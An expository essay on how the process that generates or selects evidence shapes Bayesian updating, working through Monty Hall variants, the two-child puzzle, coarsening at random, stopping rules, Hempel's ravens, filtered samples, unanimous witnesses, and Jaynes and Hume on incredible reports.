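In the Monty Hall problem, a car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and the other two hide goats. You pick door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3, revealing a goat, and offers to let you switch to door 2. Switching doubles your chances of winning the car, provided that the host always opens another door with a goat behind it, always offers the switch, and chooses at random when both of the other doors hide goats. Most people think that switching makes no difference, and when the columnist Marilyn vos Savant wrote in 1990 that it doubles your chances, she received thousands of letters, many insisting that she was wrong.

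Rosenthal (2008), in *Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl*, drops the assumption that the host chooses at random. If the car is behind door 1, let the host open door 3 with probability *q* and door 2 otherwise. If the car is behind door 2, he has to open door 3, and if it is behind door 3, he can't. The three doors were equally likely at the start, so after he opens door 3 their probabilities are in the proportions *q* to 1 to 0:

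P(car behind door 1 | host opens door 3) = *q* / (1 + *q*)

| *q* | Staying wins if he opens door 3 | Staying wins if he opens door 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

You see the same goat behind door 3 whatever *q* is, but your chance of winning by staying depends on *q* and can be anything from 0 to 1/2. You can still switch safely without knowing *q*, because staying never wins more than half the time. If you have to decide before the host opens a door, you don't need *q*, because staying wins a third of all games whatever its value.

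Rosenthal also imagines that the host slips and knocks open door 3 by accident, revealing a goat. This is equally likely whether the car is behind door 1 or door 2, so staying and switching each win half the time.

One popular argument for switching gives the right answer only when *q* is 1/2. The argument is that your door had a 1/3 chance at the start and still does, because the host was always going to show you a goat. This reasoning doesn't use *q*, so it gives 1/3 for the other hosts too. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Fallis and Lewis list more than two dozen publications, many by mathematicians and philosophers, that reach the correct answer by faulty shortcuts. Fallis and Lewis recommend asking how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, the method used to derive the formula above.

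Vos Savant's column did not state the host's rules. As far as her readers could tell, he might offer the switch only to players who had picked the car, in which case switching would always lose. Fallis and Lewis think the intended rules are clear enough. Gill (2010), in *The Monty Hall Problem is not a Probability Puzzle*, objects to the textbook habit of adding "natural" assumptions and then computing a conditional probability, and thinks the real challenge is choosing the model. Fallis and Lewis are probably right about the puzzle, but Gill's point matters more outside puzzles, because real data have no intended interpretation.

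### Mr Smith's children

Bar-Hillel and Falk, in *Some teasers concerning conditional probabilities* (1982), discuss problems in which we learn that at least one of two things has some property and want to know whether both do. In the best-known one, Mr Smith has two children, at least one of whom is a boy, and we want the probability that both are boys. The textbook answer is 1/3, because boy–boy, boy–girl, girl–boy and girl–girl are equally likely at the start and the information rules out only girl–girl.

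Bar-Hillel and Falk stress that how one gets the information matters. Suppose Mr Smith, who has two children, is out walking with a boy he introduces as his son. If he chose which child to take at random, the probability that both are boys is 1/2, because a father of two boys is twice as likely to be out with a boy as a father of one boy and one girl.

In general, let *r* be the chance of getting this information from a family with one boy, divided by the chance of getting it from a family with two. One-boy families are twice as common, so the probability of two boys is 1/(1 + 2*r*). The table applies this formula to cases from *Variations on the two-child problem* (Börgers and Nour Eddine, 2023).

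| How you learn about the boy | *r* | Probability of two boys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A school principal asks parents of boys to go to another room, and Mr Smith goes | 1 | 1/3 |
| You meet him with a child he picked at random, who is a boy | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| You meet him with a boy, but he would never take a girl on a walk | 1 | 1/3 |
| You learn that he has a son named Adam | about 1/2 | about 1/2 |
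| Every family with a boy must send one to register for the draft, and his is named Adam | about 1 | about 1/3 |

The name matters, even though every boy has one, because a family with two boys has two chances of including an Adam. Learning that there is an Adam therefore makes two boys more likely. In the draft, each family sends only one boy, chosen without regard to his name, so a family with two boys has no extra chance of sending an Adam.

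In a similar puzzle, a man named Foshee says that he has two children and that one is a boy born on a Tuesday. If he would say this whenever it was true, the probability of two boys is 13/27, or about 48%. If he picked one of his children at random and gave that child's sex and day of birth, it is 1/2. If he mentions a boy whenever he has one and then adds that boy's day of birth, it is 1/3. As the blog post *Hype about conditional probability puzzles* points out, the solver needs a model of what Foshee might have said.

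### Rules for what one will learn

The statistician Glenn Shafer argued in 1985 that a probability model should include a *protocol*, a set of rules for what one might learn and under what conditions. His *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* (1992) returns to the puzzle of the three prisoners, in a version where only one will die and one of them asks the guard to name another who will be released. If the prisoner who asked simply rules out the named man's execution, his estimate of his own risk rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever name he hears. He could then predict the increase before hearing the answer, which Bayes' rule doesn't allow.

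To do better, the prisoner needs to know how the guard chooses a name when both of the others will be released. If the guard chooses at random, the prisoner's risk stays at 1/3. Shafer says the prisoner cannot make a good Bayesian argument if he has no evidence about how the guard chooses. A policy of conditioning on whatever information comes along, without a protocol, leaves a person open to "manipulation by those supplying the information".

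Everyday information rarely comes with a protocol, but Shafer doesn't think we should ignore it for that reason. He thinks a Bayesian argument can still be persuasive if nobody chose the information in a systematically biased way. He would like to define this lack of bias more exactly, but the only obvious way he sees is to specify a random mechanism for choosing the information, which would be a protocol.

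### Coarsening at random

For cases where there is such a mechanism, statisticians have an exact condition. Let U be the set of states that a report leaves open. After "the car is not behind door 3", for example, U contains door 1 and door 2. By Bayes' rule, the probability of any state *w* in U is

P(*w* | report U) = P(*w*) × P(report U | *w*) / Σᵥ P(*v*) × P(report U | *v*)

where *v* runs over the states in U. Suppose the chance of getting this report is the same number *c* in every one of those states. Then *c* cancels, leaving P(*w*)/P(U). This is the answer people get by crossing out the states that the report rules out and rescaling the rest. If the chance differs between two states that were both possible, crossing out gives the wrong answer.

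This condition is called *coarsening at random* because it concerns a mechanism that turns the exact state into a coarser report. Gill and Grünwald (2008), in *An Algorithmic and a Geometric Characterization of Coarsening at Random*, describe it as the weakest condition that guarantees that one can ignore the mechanism. A sampling process is *ignorable* if leaving it out does not change the posterior.

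In the Monty Hall problem, the chance that the host opens door 3 is *q* if the car is behind door 1 and 1 if it is behind door 2, so the condition requires *q* = 1. But a host with *q* = 1 opens door 2 only if the car is behind door 3, so the condition fails whenever he opens door 2, and no host who follows the rules can satisfy it for both doors.

Grünwald and Halpern prove that this problem is common. The condition is certain to hold only if the possible reports never overlap, so that each state fits just one of them. If there are two possible reports and they overlap, the condition can't hold for both unless the true state is certain to fit both or certain not to. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives the example of someone who rolls a die and tells you either that the result is between 1 and 4 or that it is between 3 and 6, choosing at random if both are true. When you hear "between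 1 and 4", the probability of a 3 is 1/6, not 1/4, because half of the time a 3 would have led to the other report.

When three or more reports are possible, the condition can hold only in special arrangements. Suppose the host picks one of the two goats at random and reveals it, even if it is behind your own door. Each goat then has a 1/2 chance of being revealed wherever the car is, so crossing out the door he opens gives the right answer. If he opens door 3, the car is equally likely to be behind door 1 or door 2.

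Grünwald and Halpern conclude that the condition holds rather infrequently. That is true of reports in general, but an investigator can often make it hold. One way they describe is to choose a question without regard to the state of the world and report the true answer, whatever it is. The principal's question about boys works like this. So does the banana peel, because the door the host falls against doesn't depend on where the car is, and he would have revealed the car if it had been behind that door. This procedure covers every case in which the condition holds only if the investigator can also discard some answers and ask again, with the same chance of discarding in every state.

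### Missing and withheld data

The condition is most useful in statistics when some data are missing. Grünwald and Halpern give the example of a drug trial from which some patients drop out. Suppose 60 of 100 patients finish and their blood pressure falls by 10 points on average. If dropping out was unrelated to how well the drug worked, 10 points is a reasonable estimate for all 100. But if the drug did nothing for the 40 who left, the true average is 6.

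In *Inference and Missing Data*, Donald Rubin (1976) worked out when an analyst can ignore the process that causes data to be missing. Data are *missing at random* if, given the values we can see, the chance of this pattern of gaps doesn't depend on the values we can't see. For Bayesian inference, the parameter that governs the gaps must also be distinct from the one we want to estimate, so that learning about one wouldn't change our beliefs about the other. The parameters aren't distinct if patients hear how the trial is going and leave at a higher rate when the drug is bad. The number of dropouts is then evidence about the drug, even if no patient's decision to leave depended on their own blood pressure.

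For methods based on sampling distributions, such as significance tests, Rubin adds that the data must be *observed at random*, meaning that the chance of getting these gaps doesn't depend on the values we can see either.

In the urn experiment by López-Pérez and colleagues, the computer hid most of the blue balls because they were blue, so the data were not missing at random. The same problem arises when a researcher withholds disappointing results. Philip Dawid and James Dickey analysed this kind of selective reporting in 1977. Readers of a selective report need a model of how the researcher chose what to report, unless that choice depended only on the reported results.

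### When to stop tossing a coin

An experimenter tosses a coin 12 times and gets nine heads and three tails, the last toss being a tail. She may have planned to toss it 12 times, or she may have planned to stop at the third tail. If θ is the coin's probability of landing heads, the likelihoods are

220 × θ⁹ × (1 − θ)³ if she planned 12 tosses

55 × θ⁹ × (1 − θ)³ if she planned to stop at the third tail

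The first number counts the orders in which nine heads and three tails can occur, and the second counts those that end with a tail. Both numbers would matter to someone unsure which plan she followed, but neither depends on θ, so they cancel when we compare one value of θ with another. For example, the result is 4.8 times as probable with a coin that lands heads 75% of the time as with a fair coin. Someone who started with even odds between the two should now give the biased coin a probability of 83%, whichever plan the experimenter followed.

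We can think of the tosses she never made as missing data. Whether she made another toss depended only on the tosses we can see, so the data are missing at random and the stopping rule is ignorable.

A significance test gives different results for the two plans. The *p*-value here is the probability that a fair coin would give at least as many heads as were observed. If the plan was to toss the coin 12 times, the probability of nine or more heads is 299/4096, or 0.073. If the plan was to stop at the third tail, the probability of nine or more heads before that tail is 67/2048, or 0.033. By the usual 5% standard, the same 12 tosses are significant evidence against a fair coin only under the second plan. The results differ because the second plan fails one of Rubin's conditions. When the experimenter stops at the third tail, the tosses we can see determine which ones are missing, so the data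 are not observed at random.

Frequentists, who judge a method by how often it leads to mistakes, object that ignoring the stopping rule makes cheating easy. An experimenter who recalculates an ordinary *p*-value after every toss and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05 will conclude that a fair coin is biased if she keeps tossing long enough. Even ten evenly spaced checks on a large set of data raise the false positive rate from 5% to about 19%. If the stopping rule can make a false positive almost inevitable, it seems that anyone interpreting the result should take the rule into account.

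Bayesians reply that an experimenter's intentions have no effect on how the coin lands. Nobody may know what the stopping rule was, because experiments also end when money or patience runs out. Bayesians also point out that an experimenter can't get any posterior she likes by choosing when to stop. If the coin is fair, the likelihood ratio in favour of the biased coin has an expected value of 1 after any number of tosses. By a theorem of the mathematician Jean Ville, an experimenter who keeps tossing a fair coin until the likelihood ratio is 20 to 1 against it will then fail at least 95% of the time.

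This guarantee depends on giving the fair coin a prior probability above zero. A prior spread smoothly over all values of θ gives exactly 1/2 a probability of zero, so a patient experimenter can toss even a fair coin until the resulting 95% interval for θ excludes 1/2. The frequentist objection doesn't show that the stopping plan is evidence about the coin, though it is a good reason for a drug regulator to demand a plan in advance, since the regulator has to limit how often it approves useless drugs. If we can see every toss, the posterior should be the same under both plans.

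A similar dispute arises over picking the best of several results. Suppose a trial compares 20 treatments and someone asks how good the top-scoring one really is. Frequentists generally adjust the estimate because the treatment was picked for its high score. Dawid pointed out in 1994 that a Bayesian posterior already takes all the data into account, so it is the same whether one chose the treatment before or after seeing the scores.

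Suppose the true effects have a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the measurement errors have the same spread. A treatment that scores 3 then has an expected true effect of 1.5. The prior halves the score, and this takes the place of the frequentist adjustment. With a very wide prior, the estimate would stay close to 3, which is far too high if most treatments do little. Senn (2008), in *A note concerning a selection "paradox" of Dawid's*, explains the paradox with a model in which the treatment effects come from a common distribution, and finds it disturbing how much the answer depends on how one specifies the prior.

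This assumes that the reader sees all the data. Suppose instead that the experimenter tosses the coin in series of 12 and reports only the first series with nine heads and three tails. Any coin that can land on both sides will eventually produce such a series. The likelihood ratio between any two such coins is therefore 1, and the report is no evidence about which of them was tossed.

### Eddington's net

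The physicist Arthur Eddington gave an example of such a process in 1939. A zoologist studies sea life by casting a net with a two-inch mesh. Everything he catches is more than two inches long, and he concludes that no sea creature is shorter than that.

Suppose he has caught 50 fish and wants to compare the hypothesis that there are no small fish with the hypothesis that half of all fish are small. If the net could hold fish of any size, a catch with no small fish would favour the first hypothesis by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion. With the two-inch mesh, he would catch no small fish under either hypothesis, so the factor is 1. A zoologist who left the net out of the calculation would be almost certain that there are no small fish, even though he had no evidence for it.

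The catch is still useful for other questions. The lengths of the 50 fish are evidence about how sizes vary above two inches. If the zoologist knew from another source how many fish were in that stretch of water, a small catch would suggest that many had slipped through the mesh. A sampling process can therefore make data worthless for one hypothesis but leave them informative about another.

### How to find a black raven

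In the 1940s, the philosopher Carl Hempel raised a puzzle about what counts as evidence for a generalisation. A black raven seems to support "all ravens are black". By the same reasoning, a white shoe supports "everything that isn't black isn't a raven". The two generalisations are logically equivalent, so a white shoe should also support the claim that all ravens are black.

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1967 that even a black raven doesn't always support the hypothesis that all ravens are black. In his example, we know we live in one of two worlds. One has 100 crows, all black, and a million other birds. The other has 1,000 black crows, one white crow and a million other birds. A bird picked at random from all the birds turns out to be a black crow. This is about ten times as likely in the second world, so the black crow is good evidence that *not* all crows are black. If the bird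 had been picked at random from only the crows, finding it black would slightly favour the first world, because in the second there was a small chance of picking the white one.

Hempel replied that Good had relied on background knowledge about the two worlds, whereas his own puzzle was about what a black raven shows without such knowledge. Good doubted that evidence could be assessed that way. He imagined a perfectly logical newborn who knows the definition of a crow but nothing about the world. The newborn might think there were probably no crows, in which case "all crows are black" would be trivially true. Discovering a black crow would then make the generalisation less likely, because if crows exist, some may be other colours.

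In 1982 the philosopher Paul Horwich distinguished between different ways of coming across a black raven. If someone picks a raven and then checks its colour, it might turn out to be white, so when it is black, the generalisation that all ravens are black has passed a test. Suppose there are 100 ravens and 900 other birds, and that 300 of the other birds are black and 600 are not. One hypothesis is that all the ravens are black, and the other is that 10 of them are white.

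| How someone picks the bird | What it turns out to be | Likelihood ratio for "all ravens are black" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random from the ravens | Black | 1.11 |
| At random from all the birds | A black raven | 1.11 |
| At random from the black birds | A raven | 1.08 |
| By searching until a black raven turns up | A black raven | 1 |
| At random from the birds that aren't black | Not a raven | 1.02 |
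| At random from the birds that aren't ravens | Not black | 1 |

The ratio for a random draw from all the birds is above 1 here, unlike in Good's example, because the number of ravens is the same under both hypotheses. The last two rows also apply to Hempel's white shoe. A white swan supports the generalisation a little if someone picked it because it wasn't black, since it could have been a white raven. If someone picked it from the birds that aren't ravens, it provides no support, because no bird in that group could have been a counterexample.

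## Updating beliefs about the hypothesis and the sampling process together

In the raven examples, we knew how someone had picked each bird. More often, a reasoner has a sampling story that is probably but not certainly true, and the data are then evidence about both the story and the population. The formula for an uncertain story, which adds up the likelihoods over all the rival stories, also covers this case. Some of its results look wrong at first, such as that a tenth good result in a row can make a hypothesis less likely.

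Suppose a dealer shows a buyer items from a large batch in which either 90% or 50% of the items are good. The dealer says he picked the items at random. The buyer assigns a probability of 0.9 to this claim and 0.1 to the possibility that the dealer shows only good items. The buyer thinks this filtering is equally likely with either kind of batch.

### Ten good items out of ten

If the buyer were certain of random sampling, ten good items would have a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 0.349, with the 90% batch and 0.5¹⁰, or 0.00098, with the 50% batch. They would favour the 90% batch by 357 to 1. But a dealer who filters will show ten good items from either batch, so the likelihoods are

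90% batch: 0.9 × 0.349 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.414

50% batch: 0.9 × 0.00098 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.101

The likelihood ratio is now only 4.1. The table shows how this ratio changes with the number of items when all of them are good. The last column assumes even prior odds between the two batches.

| Good items shown | Ratio if sampling is certainly random | Ratio with a 10% chance of a filter | Probability of the filter |
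| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 14% |
| 3 | 5.8 | 3.6 | 21% |
| 6 | 34 | 5.1 | 29% |
| 10 | 357 | 4.1 | 39% |
| 20 | 127,000 | 2.1 | 65% |
| 50 | 5.8 trillion | 1.05 | 98% |

The likelihood ratio favouring the 90% batch peaks after six items and then falls towards 1, because the filter keeps both likelihoods from dropping below 0.1. The likelihood for the 50% batch gets close to 0.1 within a few items and then hardly changes. The likelihood for the 90% batch takes much longer to get there, and the ratio shrinks as it falls.

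Nine good items and one bad one are much better evidence for the 90% batch than ten good ones. A dealer who shows only good items would not have shown the bad one, so the sample must be random, which makes the ratio 39.7. Even eight good items and two bad ones give a ratio of 4.4, slightly more than ten good items give. These ratios assume that a filtering dealer never shows a bad item. If the filter lets a bad item through 1% of the time, nine good items and one bad one give a ratio of only 20.

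### When the suspicion outweighs the data

The same reasoning works for any rival story that gives the data the same probability under both hypotheses. Call that probability *c* and the prior of the rival story λ. Let L₁ be the probability of the data under random sampling if the favoured hypothesis is true, and L₀ the probability if the other one is. Then

likelihood ratio = [(1 − λ)L₁ + λ*c*] / [(1 − λ)L₀ + λ*c*]

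The denominator is never smaller than λ*c*, so the ratio can't exceed

1 + (1 − λ)L₁ / (λ*c*)

For ten good items this limit is 1 + 9 × 0.349, or 4.14, and the actual ratio is 4.10, so the value of L₀ now barely matters. If the worse batch had only 30% good items, ten good items would favour the better batch by 59,000 to 1 under random sampling, but the ratio with the filter would still be about 4.1.

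The prior over sampling processes therefore dominates the data when a rival account of the sampling gives them about the same probability under every hypothesis and λ*c* is large compared with (1 − λ)L₁. Even a filter with a prior of 10% can matter. Twenty good items in a row have a probability of only 12% under random sampling even if the batch is 90% good, so the filter is about as likely an explanation despite its low prior.

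Reducing the suspicion of a filter helps more than adding good items. If a buyer puts the chance of a filter at 10%, good items alone can never raise support above 5.1. At 1%, support peaks at 33 after nine good items, and at 0.1% it peaks at 228 after twelve.

If the probability of filtering depends on the hypothesis, a long run of good items can be evidence against the good batch. A dealer with a bad batch has more reason to filter, so suppose he filters 20% of the time with the 50% batch and 5% of the time with the 90% batch. Ten good items then favour the 90% batch by 1.9 to 1. With twenty, the ratio falls to 0.83, which slightly favours the 50% batch, and it approaches 0.25 as the run gets longer.

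### Doubt about each item and doubt about the whole sample

The filter applies to all the items or to none. The buyer might instead think that each item separately has a 10% chance of having been picked because it was good. The probability that an item is good is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.91 for the 90% batch and 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55 for the 50% batch. Each good item multiplies the odds in favour of the 90% batch by about 1.65, so ten multiply them by 154 and twenty by about 23,600. The suspicion slightly weakens the evidence from each item but doesn't limit how strong the total evidence can become. The mixture model of how people generalise from examples includes this item-by-item doubt, so even a little strong sampling eventually has a large effect in that model.

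Shared and separate doubt both give a ratio of 1.65 after one good item. They differ from the second item on, because under shared doubt the dealer filters either everything or nothing, so each good item makes it more likely that he selected the others too. A bad item then shows that he filtered nothing, and nine good items and one bad one give a ratio of 39.7. When the doubt is separate for each item, the same ten items give a ratio of 18.6, because the bad item shows only that nobody picked that item for being good, and the other nine may still have been selected.

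Many real cases lie between these two. If two unconnected dealers, each with a 10% chance of filtering, show ten good items each from the same batch, the ratios multiply to 16.8, whereas twenty good items from one dealer give only 2.1. This difference fits the definition of varied evidence given by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann. As François Claveau describes it, pieces of evidence are varied to the extent that they do not share potential reasons for being unreliable. Claveau's example is the OPERA experiment's report that neutrinos had travelled faster than light. Another experiment, ICARUS, could check the report with its own detector, but both used the same neutrino beam from the CERN laboratory, so a fault in the beam could have distorted both results.

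### Witnesses who all agree

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) applied this kind of calculation to police line-ups in *Too good to be true*. In their model, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They took or derived these figures from experiments with simulated crimes. They also assume that 1% of line-ups are biased, for example because the suspect stands out or the staff direct witnesses towards him. In a biased line-up, each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not he is guilty.

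If half of all suspects are guilty, one identification raises the probability of guilt to 79%. The probability peaks at 94% when three witnesses agree, then falls to 59% with ten and 52% with thirteen. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

Gunn and colleagues see an ancient precedent in the Sanhedrin, the high court of Jewish law, which had 23 judges in ordinary capital cases. According to the Talmud, a defendant whom all the judges found guilty went free. In Gunn and colleagues' model, a judge in unbiased proceedings votes to convict 75% of guilty defendants and 14% of innocent ones. In biased proceedings, a judge votes to convict 95% of defendants, whether guilty or innocent. If 1% of trials are biased, the probability of guilt is 99% when 20 judges vote to convict, 79% when 22 do, and 59% when all 23 do. The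 Talmud gives a different reason for the rule, which is that the court had to postpone a sentence until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence.

In a blog post with the same title as the engineers' paper, *Too good to be true*, Gelman objects that the engineers have no data on police line-ups. He also suspects that their result depends heavily on assuming independence. He is right about the numbers that matter most, since Gunn and colleagues assumed both the 1% and the 90%. He is partly right about independence. If thirteen witnesses each independently had a 52% chance of recognising the culprit, all of them would succeed in only about one in 5,000 fair line-ups. If a good view of the crime helped all of them at once, their agreement would be less surprising and confidence would fall more slowly.

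The fall also depends on how often honest witnesses fail, because unanimity lowers confidence only when honest sampling should have produced some disagreement. If the witnesses knew the culprit personally and recognised him 99% of the time, thirteen identifications would make guilt 99.7% likely with the same 1% risk of bias. Similarly, if the dealer's better batch were entirely good, a long run of good items would be no surprise, and support for that batch would rise and level off at 10.

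Gunn and colleagues' model also covers cases where the failure leaves some information in the data. Their simplest example is a test for whether a Roman pot found in Britain was made there or in Italy, where some potters contaminated their clay and so produced false positives. If the test can still distinguish slightly between the two origins in contaminated pots, a long series of positive results first lowers confidence in a British origin and then raises it again. The results make contamination almost certain, but even a weak test gives useful evidence when repeated often enough.

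Their last example is a test that computers use to check whether a large number is prime. The test wrongly passes a composite number at most a quarter of the time, so repeating it 64 times should reduce the risk to 2⁻¹²⁸. But if the program has been in memory for a month, there is a chance of about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ that a memory error has flipped a bit that makes it accept every number. That is more than 2⁸⁰ times the intended risk. Repeating the test doesn't reduce the chance of this error, but error-correcting memory does.

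### Telepathy and miracles

The physicist E. T. Jaynes used a telepathy experiment to make the same point about fraud and error. *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his probability textbook, describes a report that Gloria Stewart correctly guessed 9,410 of 37,100 cards. Chance alone would give 20%, or 7,420 cards, with a standard deviation of 77. Her score of 25.4% is nearly 26 standard deviations above that. Such a result is about 10¹³⁶ times more probable if she could guess cards at this rate than if she was guessing by pure chance.

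Jaynes was not convinced, because chance and telepathy are not the only hypotheses. The researchers might have made mistakes in their records, Mrs Stewart might have used a small mirror, or somebody might have invented the data or left out her bad days. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", whether or not anyone intended it. Deception could produce the reported score as easily as telepathy could, so the score cannot change the odds between them. He gives telepathy a prior of 1 in 10 billion. If deception has a prior of even 1 in 10,000, it is a million times as likely as telepathy both before and after the experiment. The data rule out chance, so deception becomes almost certain even though it was improbable before the experiment.

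Leaving out bad days would be selective sampling, and it would not have to be extreme to produce Mrs Stewart's success rate. Suppose she guessed in runs of 25 cards and someone discarded every run with fewer than five hits. By chance alone, about two fifths of the runs would be discarded, and the reported success rate would be 25.4%, the same as hers.

According to Jaynes, advocates of telepathy will persuade scientists only by making deception seem less probable to readers than telepathy. He had met the same disbelief over a method for analysing signals that he had worked on with a student. He thinks readers would have believed a 50% improvement, but the method was better by orders of magnitude, and they found it easier to believe that its inventors were charlatans. He and his student won them over by giving away the program so that doubters could try it on their own data. Doubters could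 still have suspected deception if the inventors had only chosen more examples themselves.

The philosopher David Hume argued in 1748 that testimony cannot establish a miracle unless it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. Under Bayes' rule, a report makes an event more likely than not only if a true report was more probable beforehand than a false one. But Hume's comparison is easy to misapply. In 1767 Richard Price, who had published Thomas Bayes's essay on probability, objected that we believe newspapers about lottery results, although the odds against any particular ticket winning are enormous.

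How far to trust a report of an improbable event depends on how likely a false report is to describe that same event. Suppose a lottery has 10 million tickets and the newspaper prints a wrong number once in 1,000 draws. If its errors are misprints, equally likely to produce any wrong number, a misprint is very unlikely to produce the number reported, and that ticket is 99.9% likely to have won. If all the errors are hoaxes by the holder of one ticket, a report that this ticket won has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being true. A report of a miracle is more like the hoax case if people have a reason to invent miracles but not other stories.

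The number of witnesses matters less than whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose that a miracle has a prior of 1 in 10 billion and that each independent witness favours it by 1,000 to 1. Four witnesses would make it about 99% likely. But if there is also a one-in-a-million chance of a hoax that fools every witness, no number of witnesses can raise the probability above 1 in 10,000. Jaynes quotes the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace as saying that people who recount miracles reduce the belief they want to inspire. Jaynes adds that the sceptics can be wrong, as educated people were about meteorites until a fall at L'Aigle in 1803 left fragments that French scientists could study.

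### Learning about the witness from the report

Bovens and Hartmann proposed a simple model of how a report should change trust in the person who gives it. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare it with a rival model. A witness is either completely reliable or a randomiser, who says "yes" with some fixed probability whatever the truth is. Let *h* be the prior of the claim, *r* the prior that the witness is reliable, and *a* the chance that a randomiser says "yes". After a "yes",

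P(claim) = *h*(*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*) / (*hr* + (1 − *r*)*a*)

P(reliable) = *hr* / (*hr* + (1 − *r*)*a*)

Merdes and colleagues imagine a reader who sees an acquaintance claim on social media that vaccines cause autism. Suppose she gives the claim a 1% chance of being true and her acquaintance an 80% chance of being reliable, and that *a*, the chance that an unreliable source would make the claim, is 50%. After she reads the post, her probability for the claim should rise to 8%, and her probability that the acquaintance is reliable should fall to 7%. If she made only one of these changes, she would draw too much or too little from the post.

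An implausible claim can end up more credible than a plausible one. In *Testimony* (2003), Bovens and Hartmann discuss reports that are "too odd not to be true". Suppose two independent witnesses name the same suspect. Each has a 50% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable witness names a suspect at random. If there are two equally likely suspects, the one they name is guilty with a probability of 90%. If there are 100, the probability is 99%, even though that suspect's guilt was much less probable beforehand. It is higher because two witnesses naming suspects at random are much less likely to agree when there are 100 to choose from. The argument fails if the witnesses could have agreed on a story or read the same newspaper, because then even unreliable witnesses could agree without coincidence.

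A reasoner also has to remember how beliefs about the claim and the source are connected. If the batches start at even odds, the probabilities after the dealer has shown ten good items are as follows.

| | Random sample | Only good items shown | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% batch | 61% | 19% | 80% |
| 50% batch | 0.2% | 19% | 20% |
| Total | 61% | 39% | 100% |

Suppose the eleventh item is bad. This rules out the filter and leaves only the first column. The 90% batch was already far ahead in that column, so its overall probability rises from 80% to 98.6%. A buyer who remembered only the totals would treat the two questions as independent and lower that probability to 45%, since a bad item is five times as likely with the 50% batch.

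Merdes and colleagues find this error in models that update belief and trust after each report and then treat them as unrelated. They think people could avoid it only by remembering every report and recalculating from the start, which they consider unrealistic. In a case as simple as the dealer's, though, keeping the four probabilities inside the table is enough.

Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, derive this way of reasoning from general principles. Someone who fully trusts a stated process updates only on the ratio of the likelihoods, so their posterior stays the same if the evidence becomes a thousand times rarer under every hypothesis. Noor and Yang drop the requirement that only the ratio matters but keep the other principles behind Bayes' rule. They prove that the person must then reason as if the data came from the stated process with a fixed probability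 and otherwise from a fixed rival process.

In Noor and Yang's example, a message from your sibling's number asks for money. If your sibling texts often, the request is probably real. If your sibling almost never texts, the same message is more likely to be a scam, even if the ratio of their chance of texting when in need to their chance of texting when not in need is the same. Trust in the stated process falls whenever the evidence was more probable under a rival process. Noor and Yang cite a 2026 experiment by Saeed in which people updated less, on average, when the signal was rarer under both hypotheses.

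### Dropping a story when the data are too improbable

Under Bayes' rule, the buyer never fully accepts the dealer's story, and fully rejects it only if an item contradicts it. *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (Ortoleva, 2012) describes a person who works with one account at a time. She starts with the account she finds most probable and applies Bayes' rule within it, as long as the news had a probability above some threshold. Otherwise, she reweighs all the accounts she can conceive of in light of the news, adopts the one that is now most probable, and updates within it.

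A buyer who follows this rule with a threshold of 5% first accepts random sampling. If the two batches start at even odds, the probability of drawing 21 good items under random sampling is 5.5%, so she keeps that assumption and favours the 90% batch by 229,000 to 1. The next good item reduces the probability to 4.9%. She reconsiders, finds the filter more probable, and returns to even odds. A buyer who follows Bayes' rule throughout favours the 90% batch by 1.98 to 1 after 21 items and 1.89 to 1 after 22. The threshold rule makes the first buyer far too confident just before she switches, and then makes her react much too strongly to one item.

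It still responds more slowly to the data than using only the best-fitting account, the most common strategy in Aina and Schneider's experiments. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) calls that strategy the best-fit rule. In the dealer example, a buyer who follows it adopts the filter after the first good item, because the filter gave that item a probability of 1 and random sampling gave it 0.7. She ignores her earlier belief that random sampling was nine times as likely as the filter.

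Working with one account can still make sense. Ortoleva's rule covers news to which a person had given a probability of zero, where Bayes' rule gives no answer. For instance, a buyer who was certain that the dealer filtered could not use Bayes' rule to respond to a bad item. Considering every possible account also takes effort. The usual objection to dropping accounts is that someone who departs from Bayes' rule may accept a Dutch book, a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. Weinstein (2012), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, shows that a person who rarely changes models is exposed only to small losses of this kind.

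Another problem with a threshold on the probability of the data is that this probability depends on how much detail one includes. A sample of 90 good items and 10 bad ones is what one would expect from the 90% batch, but any particular order of those 100 items has a probability of less than 1 in 100 trillion. Statisticians therefore use *predictive checks*, in which they compare a chosen feature of the data with the same feature in data simulated from the model, and estimate how often the model would produce something at least as extreme.

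Predictive checks can reveal that none of the accounts being considered is right. Suppose the dealer shows 20 items that are alternately good and bad. The bad items rule out the filter, and the ten good ones favour the 50% batch by 27,000 to 1. But random draws from that batch would alternate perfectly in only about one in 500,000 samples. Someone probably arranged the items, so they may not be evidence about the batch. The buyer cannot discover this by applying Bayes' rule to random sampling and the filter alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which discusses automated research, makes the general point that rescaling the probabilities of models that all predict badly can hide the need for a new hypothesis.

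### What a suspicion has to predict

A reasoner who may doubt the sampling may seem able to protect any belief from any evidence. For example, someone who is sure that a batch is bad can dismiss ten good items as a trick. Economists who model beliefs face the same problem. In the working-paper version of his article, Ortoleva (2010) points out that his rule would fit any beliefs if a person could consider every prior equally likely and choose freely among those that fit best. He therefore requires that the priors and their weights always leave a single best choice.

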